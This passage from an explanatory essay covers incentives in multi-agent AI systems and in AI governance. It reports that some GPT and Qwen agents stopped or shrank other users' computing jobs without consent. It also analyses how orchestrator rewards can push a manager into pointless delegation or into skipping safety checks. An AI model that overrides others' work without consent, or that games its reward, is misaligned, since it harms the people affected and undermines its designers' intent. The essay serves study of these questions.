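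Teams scored lower than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 for the other models.

The researchers then changed the teams' instructions. In one version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points.

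| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, giving the team a safety lead worked slightly better on average than replacing the team with a single agent. On the recommender task, a safety lead alone made almost no difference. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably close the gap on either task, and neither did having the agents review one another's work.

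Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9. The adjustment also accounted for most of the benefit of the safety lead, but almost none of the benefit of the specification, which seems to have made the coders' decisions more cautious. On the recommender, the adjustment explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage. The researchers assigned the team structures but only observed the behaviours, so the adjustment doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

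The sepsis results resemble the shared check. When everyone is responsible, the workers have to guess who will act, and naming one of them removes that uncertainty. But the experiment did not vary payoffs. The safety score was the researchers' measurement, and no agent received a reward for it or lost anything by running a test. The teams differed only in their prompts, roles and communication channels.

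The instructions may explain the behaviour as well as the payoffs do. A coder that noticed a fault outside its module and left it alone was keeping to its assignment, as it had been trained to do. The safety lead was assigned the whole system and had permission to change other coders' files. To test the payoff explanation, researchers would have to keep the prompts fixed and train the workers on different rewards.

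Other work confirms that a team's results can change while its rewards stay the same. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) paired a strong manager with a weak worker on 200 software problems. The worker alone solved 51% of them. The pair solved 53% when the manager only reviewed finished work, and 62% when the manager also directed the investigation and wrote the plan.

### One agent for each user

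*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each act for a different user, as in the delegation games, but draw on a shared resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinator serving all the users, in 77 scenarios across four settings and with up to five models.

The gap was largest in a setting where 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the highest possible value, a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

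Free-riding can't explain the inactivity here, even though each worker in the shared check also becomes less likely to act as the team grows. An agent that never acted got none of its own user's jobs done, and no other agent had a reason to do them. An agent that cared only about its own user would have started early and taken as much of the budget as it could.

Conflicting interests better explain why agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did, although the conflict was the same, so the users' interests alone don't determine how an agent behaves. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it.

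Paliskara and colleagues added a lead to the Claude teams, gave it no jobs of its own, and told it to create as much total value as possible. Teams with a lead did better at every size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The lead had a different goal from the other agents, but that goal came from a prompt rather than a reward.

Elsewhere the remedies had little to do with payoffs:

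- When four users' agents competed to merge code changes before a deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.
- At a fully booked clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, without those instructions, achieved 84.3%.
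- When personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, the agent that placed it had often not yet seen a message containing a user's request. Letting only a lead check out barely helped. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with about 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

The researchers also scored the agents on a goal the agents had not been given. In the computing task, the score was the total value of everyone's jobs. Each agent was instructed to serve one user and didn't know those values. A low total therefore shows that the arrangement served the group badly, but not that each agent failed at its own task.

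### How developers train managing models

Developers use rewards directly when they train a team of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the methods. An orchestration trace is a record of when a manager creates workers, what it asks them to do, what they send back, and how it combines their answers.

The most common approach is to train only the manager and freeze the workers, so only the manager has a payoff in the training game. Frozen workers can't learn to free-ride or collude, but they also can't learn to check more carefully, and they keep the habits they learned in earlier training. Because their ways of responding stay fixed while the manager learns, they are closer to the weather in Tsebelis's argument than to an opponent.

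Training managers and workers together brings back the problem of shared rewards. Zhang describes lazy workers that contribute almost nothing but receive equal credit, and managers that send nearly every task to one slightly better worker. Joint training can also become unstable, and one method addresses this by normalising the training signal separately for each agent. Few methods try to measure the effect of a particular contribution. Of the 84 works in the survey, only one estimates how the result would have differed if an agent had sent a different message.

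#### Paying a manager to delegate

It is especially hard to assign credit for the decision to create a worker, because the designer never sees what the manager would have done alone. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, gave the manager of its agent swarm the reward

*r* = *r*_perf + *λ*₁*r*_parallel + *λ*₂*r*_finish.

The first term rewards success at the task, the second rewards work done in parallel, and the third rewards having every worker finish. A manager may never learn to delegate without the extra terms, but they may also lead it to create workers that do nothing useful. Suppose success is worth 1, and the manager succeeds 80% of the time alone and 75% of the time after splitting the task pointlessly. It earns more by splitting whenever the bonus for parallel work exceeds 0.05. Moonshot therefore reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero over the course of training. Its public report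 doesn't give the schedule or enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

#### The Conductor

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a manager with 7 billion parameters to direct much larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The manager writes a plan of up to five steps, giving each step an instruction, a worker and a list of earlier answers that the worker may see. The manager is the only model trained, and it gets a reward of 0 if a program can't read the plan, 0.5 if the plan is readable but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right.

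The Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model. During training it learned to prompt workers to plan, verify and refine their answers. It got no reward for verification itself, but had an incentive to order checks because they made the final answer more likely to be right. It has no such incentive to check anything the answer key leaves out, such as whether a correct program is also safe to run. It also has no incentive to limit worker calls, since they don't reduce its reward.

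#### Separate credit for separate decisions

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) addresses both the credit problem and the number of calls. Its system, DEORCH, uses reinforcement learning to train only the manager. The manager splits the task, then decides how workers should handle each part, for example with one worker, a debate or a review. A separate program chooses the workers.

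During training, the manager tries several ways of splitting each task and several working arrangements for each split. Suppose it tries two splits with two arrangements each, a success is worth 1, and, for now, calls carry no penalty.

| Split | Arrangement | Result | Credit for the split | Credit for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One worker | 0 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| A | Review | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
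| B | One worker | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| B | Review | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

An arrangement's credit is its result minus the average result for the same split. A split's credit is its average result minus the average over all splits. A shared reward would discourage everything in the first row, including the good split. Like a difference reward, this method compares a result with an alternative, but it uses an average of other choices instead of the result without a particular worker.

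The credit for arrangements also includes a penalty for calls. An arrangement of quality *Q* that uses *c* calls gets a reward of *Q*e^(−*βc*), where *β* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty doesn't apply to the choice of split. A failure with *Q* = 0 gets no reward, so the manager can't gain by making few calls and failing.

Across eight benchmarks, training both decisions from one shared result gave an average score of 48.5%. Making the decisions in two stages raised the score to 49.2%, and telling the manager how well the available workers suited each part raised it to 49.6%. Separate credit raised it further to 51.9%, with 7.78 calls per task. Adding the charge cut calls to 5.35 per task and lowered the score to 51.5%. A version of the Conductor adapted to the same workers scored 44.0% with 6.16 calls per task.

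Such a charge can discourage checking. Suppose one call gives an average quality of 0.90, and two more calls for review raise it to 0.95. The manager skips the review whenever *β* is above about 0.027. This is the same trade-off as in the shared check, except that one party now makes the decision and receives the benefit. If the quality score gives rare failures less weight than the designer wants, the designer would have to increase that weight or exempt safety checks from the charge.

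### Contracts, mediators and payments

The private payment in the shared check assumes that a model responds to incentives. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so when a prompt describes the incentives. Its 1,535 scenarios are two-player games based on AI risks, such as a game in which two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Across 15 models, the players reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, both players cooperated 47% of the time.

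The way the prompt presented a game strongly affected how models played. Adding explicit payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories made models 10.6 percentage points less likely to reach the best total payoff. When the prompt gave only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with no story, models reached the equilibrium of mutual defection about 91% of the time. Payoffs therefore predicted models' behaviour much better when the prompt contained nothing else.

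Cobben and colleagues then added five arrangements to the prompts for six of the models: messages, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. No model paid a penalty or received a payment, and none was trained under the new rules. The models reached the best total more often under all five arrangements. Gains over the 62% baseline ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator.

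With the payoffs in the first section, a fine of more than 2 for defecting would, in theory, make cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A mediator's recommendation doesn't change the payoffs, so defecting remains dominant. Yet with a mediator, the models reached the best total in about 93% of all scenarios. Nearly a third of the scenarios are Prisoner's Dilemmas, so the models must have cooperated in most of those too. They were probably following the recommendation as they would any other instruction.

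Contracts and messages led to more crashes in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve does best by going straight, and models often did so when told in the prompt that the other party would swerve. Both players could reason this way at once and crash.

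## Users, developers and regulators

Most of the games so far take place inside one AI system or one company. Evolutionary models of AI governance apply the same approach to whole populations. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models populations of developers, regulators and users. Developers are the subordinates, regulators are the controllers, and both get their income from users. A government acts as designer by setting fines and rewards.

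### The payoffs

Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts an AI system and uses it, or does neither. The developer either complies with safety rules or ignores them, and the regulator either enforces the rules or does not.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *b*_U | User's benefit from a safe system | 4 |
| *ε* | Risk factor: the fraction of *b*_U that an unsafe system brings (negative if it does net harm) | 0.2 or −0.1 |
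| *b*_P | Developer's income when the user adopts the system | 4 |
| *c*_P | Developer's cost of complying | 0.5 |
| *u* | Fine for a developer caught not complying | 1.5 |
| *b*_R | Regulator's funding when the user adopts the system | 4 |
| *c*_R | Regulator's cost of enforcing | 0.5 or 5 |
| *v* | Regulator's cost of punishing a developer | 0.5 |
| *b*_fo | Regulator's reward for catching an unsafe developer | 0 or more |

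The values are the ones Alalawi and colleagues used in simulations, except that the two values of *ε* come from a later experiment with language models. With *c*_R at 0.5, the payoffs are:

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | *b*_U = 4 | *b*_P − *c*_P = 3.5 | *b*_R − *c*_R = 3.5 |
| Trusts | Complies | Does not | *b*_U = 4 | *b*_P − *c*_P = 3.5 | *b*_R = 4 |
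| Trusts | Does not | Enforces | *εb*_U = 0.8 or −0.4 | *b*_P − *u* = 2.5 | *b*_R − *c*_R − *v* + *b*_fo = 3 + *b*_fo |
| Trusts | Does not | Does not | *εb*_U = 0.8 or −0.4 | *b*_P = 4 | *b*_R = 4 |
| Does not | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −*c*_P = −0.5 | −*c*_R = −0.5 |
| Does not | Complies | Does not | 0 | −*c*_P = −0.5 | 0 |
| Does not | Does not | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −*c*_R = −0.5 |
| Does not | Does not | Does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

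### How strategies spread

Evolutionary game theory doesn't assume that anyone works out a best response. Instead, people and companies now and then compare their payoff with that of someone in the same role, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If *x* is the share of users who trust, the simplest version of the model has *x* change at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff from trusting − payoff from not trusting).

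Trust spreads among users as long as trusting gives them a higher payoff than distrusting. For a given difference in payoff, it spreads fastest when half of the users trust and half don't. Similar equations describe developers and regulators.

That version assumes infinitely large populations. Alalawi and colleagues also simulate populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, where chance matters. With their settings, a user copies someone earning 1 more about 52% of the times they meet, and someone earning 1 less about 48% of the time. Very rarely, somebody tries a random strategy. The simulation gives the share of time that the populations spend in each of the eight combinations in the table.

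An evolutionary model shows whether the populations would ever reach a Nash equilibrium, while solving for the equilibrium only identifies it. In this game, the populations sometimes circle an equilibrium without settling, and sometimes stay in a bad one when a better one exists.

### Regulators with no reward for enforcing

Suppose first that *b*_fo is 0. If the user trusts and the developer complies, the regulator gets 3.5 by enforcing and 4 by not enforcing. If the developer does not comply, the regulator gets 3 by enforcing and still gets 4 by not enforcing. If the user doesn't trust, the regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing. Not enforcing is therefore the regulator's dominant strategy.

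Without enforcement, a developer that complies gets 0.5 less than one that doesn't, so no developer complies. If *ε* is 0.2, users gain 0.8 from an unsafe system, so they use it. If *ε* is −0.1, they would lose 0.4, so they don't use it. The size of the fine makes no difference because no regulator imposes it.

### A reward for catching unsafe developers

The government can reward regulators with *b*_fo for each unsafe developer they catch. If all users trust and no developer complies, a regulator then gets 3 + *b*_fo for enforcing and 4 for not enforcing. The reward must therefore exceed 1, or *c*_R + *v* in general, to have any effect.

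Suppose it is 2. If all users trust, regulators and developers are now playing the inspection game, with a mixed equilibrium in which

share of regulators enforcing = *c*_P / *u* = 1/3

share of developers not complying = *c*_R / (*b*_fo − *v*) = 1/3.

Here too, raising the reward makes developers safer. Increasing it from 2 to 5.5 cuts non-compliance from a third to a tenth, while doubling the fine only halves enforcement. In the infinite-population version, the shares can keep circling this equilibrium. In the simulations with 100 of each party and a positive *ε*, users always trust, and a large enough reward produces a mixture of safe and unsafe development. If enforcing costs 5, the reward has to exceed 5.5 before regulators respond.

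When *ε* is negative, Alalawi and colleagues find that trust never develops in the finite populations, whatever the reward. Yet at the mixed equilibrium with *ε* at −0.1, trust is still a best response, since two thirds of developers comply and a trusting user averages about 2.5. Users gain by trusting whenever more than 9% of developers comply. Trust doesn't develop because each party loses by moving first. When no one trusts, a developer that complies loses 0.5, a regulator that enforces loses 0.5, and a user who trusts loses 0.4.

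The paper also lists a state with full trust, full compliance and no enforcement as stable for negative *ε*. This appears to be a mistake, because any developer in that state would gain 0.5 by not complying.

### Users who trust only a good regulator

In the third version, regulators' records are public, and users can adopt **conditional trust**, which means using an AI system only if its regulator enforces the rules. When users do this, the payoffs become:

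| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Does not | Enforces | 0.8 or −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + *b*_fo |
| Does not | Does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its funding. Even if every developer complies and the government offers no reward, enforcing brings 3.5 instead of 0. Conditional trust, compliance and enforcement together form an equilibrium if

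*c*_R < *b*_R and *c*_P < *u*.

The risk factor doesn't appear in these conditions because no developer is unsafe at this equilibrium. The populations can also leave the state in which no one trusts. A conditional user gets 0 while regulators are idle, the same as a user who never adopts, so conditional trust can spread by chance until enforcing becomes worthwhile. With *c*_R at 0.5, Alalawi and colleagues find that this leads to safe and widely used systems for both positive and negative *ε*, at every reward level they tried.

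If enforcing costs 5, a regulator gets −1 by enforcing and 0 by stopping. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off. With *ε* at 0.2, they get nothing instead of the 0.8 they would have got from an unsafe system.

This version of the game lets users choose only between conditional trust and never adopting. Suppose instead that a share *s* of users trust conditionally and the rest trust regardless of what the regulator does. If all developers comply, a regulator gets 3.5 by enforcing and 4(1 − *s*) by not enforcing, so it enforces if *s* is more than 1/8. A small share of conditional users can therefore protect everyone. But while regulators enforce, conditional users get the same payoff of 4 as the others, or slightly less if they have to spend time looking up a regulator's record, so each user would rather leave the checking to someone else, as with the safety check that any worker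 could make.

### Users who check for themselves

In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds, and each check lowers the user's payoff by *m*. Trust here means checking less often. A fixed fine for unsafe developers replaces regulators, who are no longer a party.

Users can always adopt, never adopt, or check every round and adopt only if the developer was safe in the round before. In two other strategies, users start by checking every round and may later check only a quarter of the time. In the first, they do this after three safe rounds in a row and keep adopting. In the second, they stop adopting after three unsafe rounds in a row, but still check occasionally in case the developer has improved.

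As in the earlier model, a safe system is worth 4 to the user, a sale is worth 4 to the developer, and safety costs the developer 0.5 per round. An unsafe system is worth −0.8 to the user. If users always adopt, developers do better by being safe only when the fine exceeds 0.5. If users check every round, a safe developer averages 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one makes a sale only in the first round and averages at most 0.4, so developers have a reason to be safe even without a fine. Bashir and colleagues write that longer relationships make unsafe development more attractive unless penalties also grow, but their formula implies that longer relationships make it less attractive when users check.

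Checking every round is better for a user than adopting blindly if the share of unsafe developers is more than *m*/0.72. With *m* at 0.1, that is about 14%. Once nearly all developers are safe, users therefore do better by no longer checking every round, and a fine below 0.5 is then too small to keep developers safe. Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can be stable:

- Users adopt safe systems, if the fine exceeds the cost of safety.
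- Users adopt unsafe systems, if these still bring some benefit and the fine is below the cost of safety.
- Users adopt nothing and developers are unsafe, if unsafe systems do net harm. This outcome remains stable however large the fine is.

In simulations with a fine of only 0.1, developers in the infinite-population version became safe when the cost of checking, *m*, was low, switched between safe and unsafe when *m* was 0.5, and ended up unsafe and without users when *m* was 1. Safety was more robust when users and developers learned by trial and error, using a simple form of reinforcement learning. When they experimented at random 1% of the time, most developers were still safe at *m* = 1, but safety collapsed at *m* = 2. When they did so 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at *m* = 2. Random experiments keep a few vigilant users in the population, enough to make unsafe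 development risky.

Developers in this model are either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds. A developer that could switch would gain 0.4 by becoming unsafe in the last round, when it has no future sales to lose.

### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the three roles. In each game, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now old, played all three roles, and the players could not communicate. The table shows the main tendencies in single-round games.

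| Setting | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trust, *c*_R = 0.5 | Users trust only if *ε* is positive | Little trust, except at moderate rewards when *ε* is positive | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Ordinary trust, *c*_R = 5 | Users trust only if *ε* is positive, and developers are unsafe | Little trust | Trust, compliance and enforcement |
| Conditional trust, *c*_R = 0.5 | Trust, compliance and enforcement | Mostly as predicted | No trust, compliance or enforcement |
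| Conditional trust, *c*_R = 5 | Little trust or enforcement | More trust and compliance than predicted | Mostly as predicted |

Some of these choices were mistakes for a party trying to maximise its payoff. With ordinary trust and *ε* at 0.2, the user gets either 4 or 0.8 by trusting and 0 by not trusting, so trusting is dominant. GPT-4o in the user's role still mostly refused to trust when the cost of enforcement was 5, although that cost is not part of the user's payoff.

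The researchers ran games of ten rounds, in which players could react to earlier choices. When GPT-4o played, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while users' trust stayed low. When Mistral Large played, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered. The researchers also tested giving one player at a time a personality, such as a strict regulator or a risk-averse user. The two models then behaved more alike, and in most cases there was no trust, compliance or enforcement.

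Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed public mistrust of AI from their training data, but did not test this. They also mention that language models can have trouble with mathematical reasoning. Since two models responded to the same payoffs in opposite ways, the results are poor evidence of how people or governments would respond.

They are not a direct test of the evolutionary model either, because nobody in the experiment copied more successful players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of races between AI developers. Its evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 99.2% of the time at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. A Qwen model told that the game was about technology never chose the unsafe option at any level of risk. When the story changed but the payoffs stayed the same, it chose the unsafe option up to about 33%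 of the time.

### Who funds the regulator

In the three-party game, the regulator's funding depends on adoption, and Buscemi and colleagues suggest that it could come from a tax on AI sales. When users trust unconditionally, the regulator receives 4 for every system in use, safe or unsafe. But the link between funding and adoption is also why conditional trust gives the regulator a reason to enforce. If the government paid it a fixed 4 whether or not anyone used AI, enforcing would lower its payoff by 0.5 even when every user trusted conditionally.

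If developers could also choose their regulator, those with unconditional users would prefer an idle one. A developer gets 4 under an idle regulator and at most 3.5 under a strict one, so it would pay up to 0.5 for leniency, and the regulator would also save the cost of enforcement. A developer with conditional users would choose a strict regulator, because it gets 3.5 under a strict one and at most 0 under an idle one. Whether industry funding corrupts regulators in this model therefore depends on what users know.

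*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators that a government licenses and pays. Investing in good detection methods lowers a regulator's payoff by 1. Companies see whether the regulator has invested before they decide how safe to be, and in the cases of most interest they act safely only if it has.

| Government's payment | Regulator that invests | Regulator that does not |
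|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 unless the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty fails here because a good regulator has nobody to catch, since companies behave well under it, and a poor regulator catches nobody. The second payment rewards regulators for deterring unsafe behaviour. In the simulations, it made investment common, though not universal, and reduced unsafe behaviour. The payment works only if the government discovers what regulators have missed. Otherwise every regulator receives the 1.2, and those that don't invest earn more. Bova and colleagues compare complacent regulators with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

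### When users cannot see the record

Conditional trust requires users to know which regulators enforce the rules. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators as a fourth party with payoffs of their own. A commentator gains *b*_I for a correct recommendation and loses *c*_w for a wrong one. Investigating costs *c*_I and guarantees a correct recommendation, while guessing is wrong with probability *p*_w. If users follow the recommendations, investigating is worthwhile when

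*c*_I < *p*_w(*b*_I + *c*_w).

When *p*_w is 0.5 and *c*_w is 1, a commentator will investigate for any positive *b*_I if investigating costs 0.5, but only for a *b*_I above 9 if it costs 5. When commentators report on regulators, full cooperation is stable if the condition for investigating holds along with the two earlier conditions, *c*_R < *b*_R and *c*_P < *u*.

Commentators can also investigate developers directly. A developer exposed as unsafe loses its users, which deters unsafe development even if regulators do nothing. This avoids the cost of enforcement, but safety then depends on commentators whose reputations suffer when they are wrong. Balabanova and colleagues find that when commentators care little about their reputations, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

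### Numbers that nobody has measured

Balabanova and colleagues note that clear data on the effects of different regulatory mechanisms don't yet exist. The payoffs in these models are illustrative, and the conclusions depend on them. Conditional trust works when enforcement costs a regulator less than the payoff of 4 it gets from adoption. The simulations use one cost below 4 (0.5) and one above it (5), and nobody knows where real regulators fall. Alalawi and colleagues point out that testing frontier AI systems is already expensive and requires scarce experts and computing power.

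The payoff table also assumes that an enforcing regulator catches every unsafe developer. If it catches only a fraction *d*, developers comply only when *du* exceeds *c*_P, so with the values used here it must catch more than a third of them. The table includes harm to users but not to anyone else. If an unsafe system gives its user a payoff of 0.8 and does 3 units of harm to other people, users still adopt it.

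Learning by imitation describes a large population better than it describes a handful of frontier developers or a single national regulator. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead instead of copying their peers. Such a company could predict that a regulator will stop enforcing once everyone complies, and prepare for this, whereas a developer in the evolutionary model changes strategy only after seeing another developer profit.
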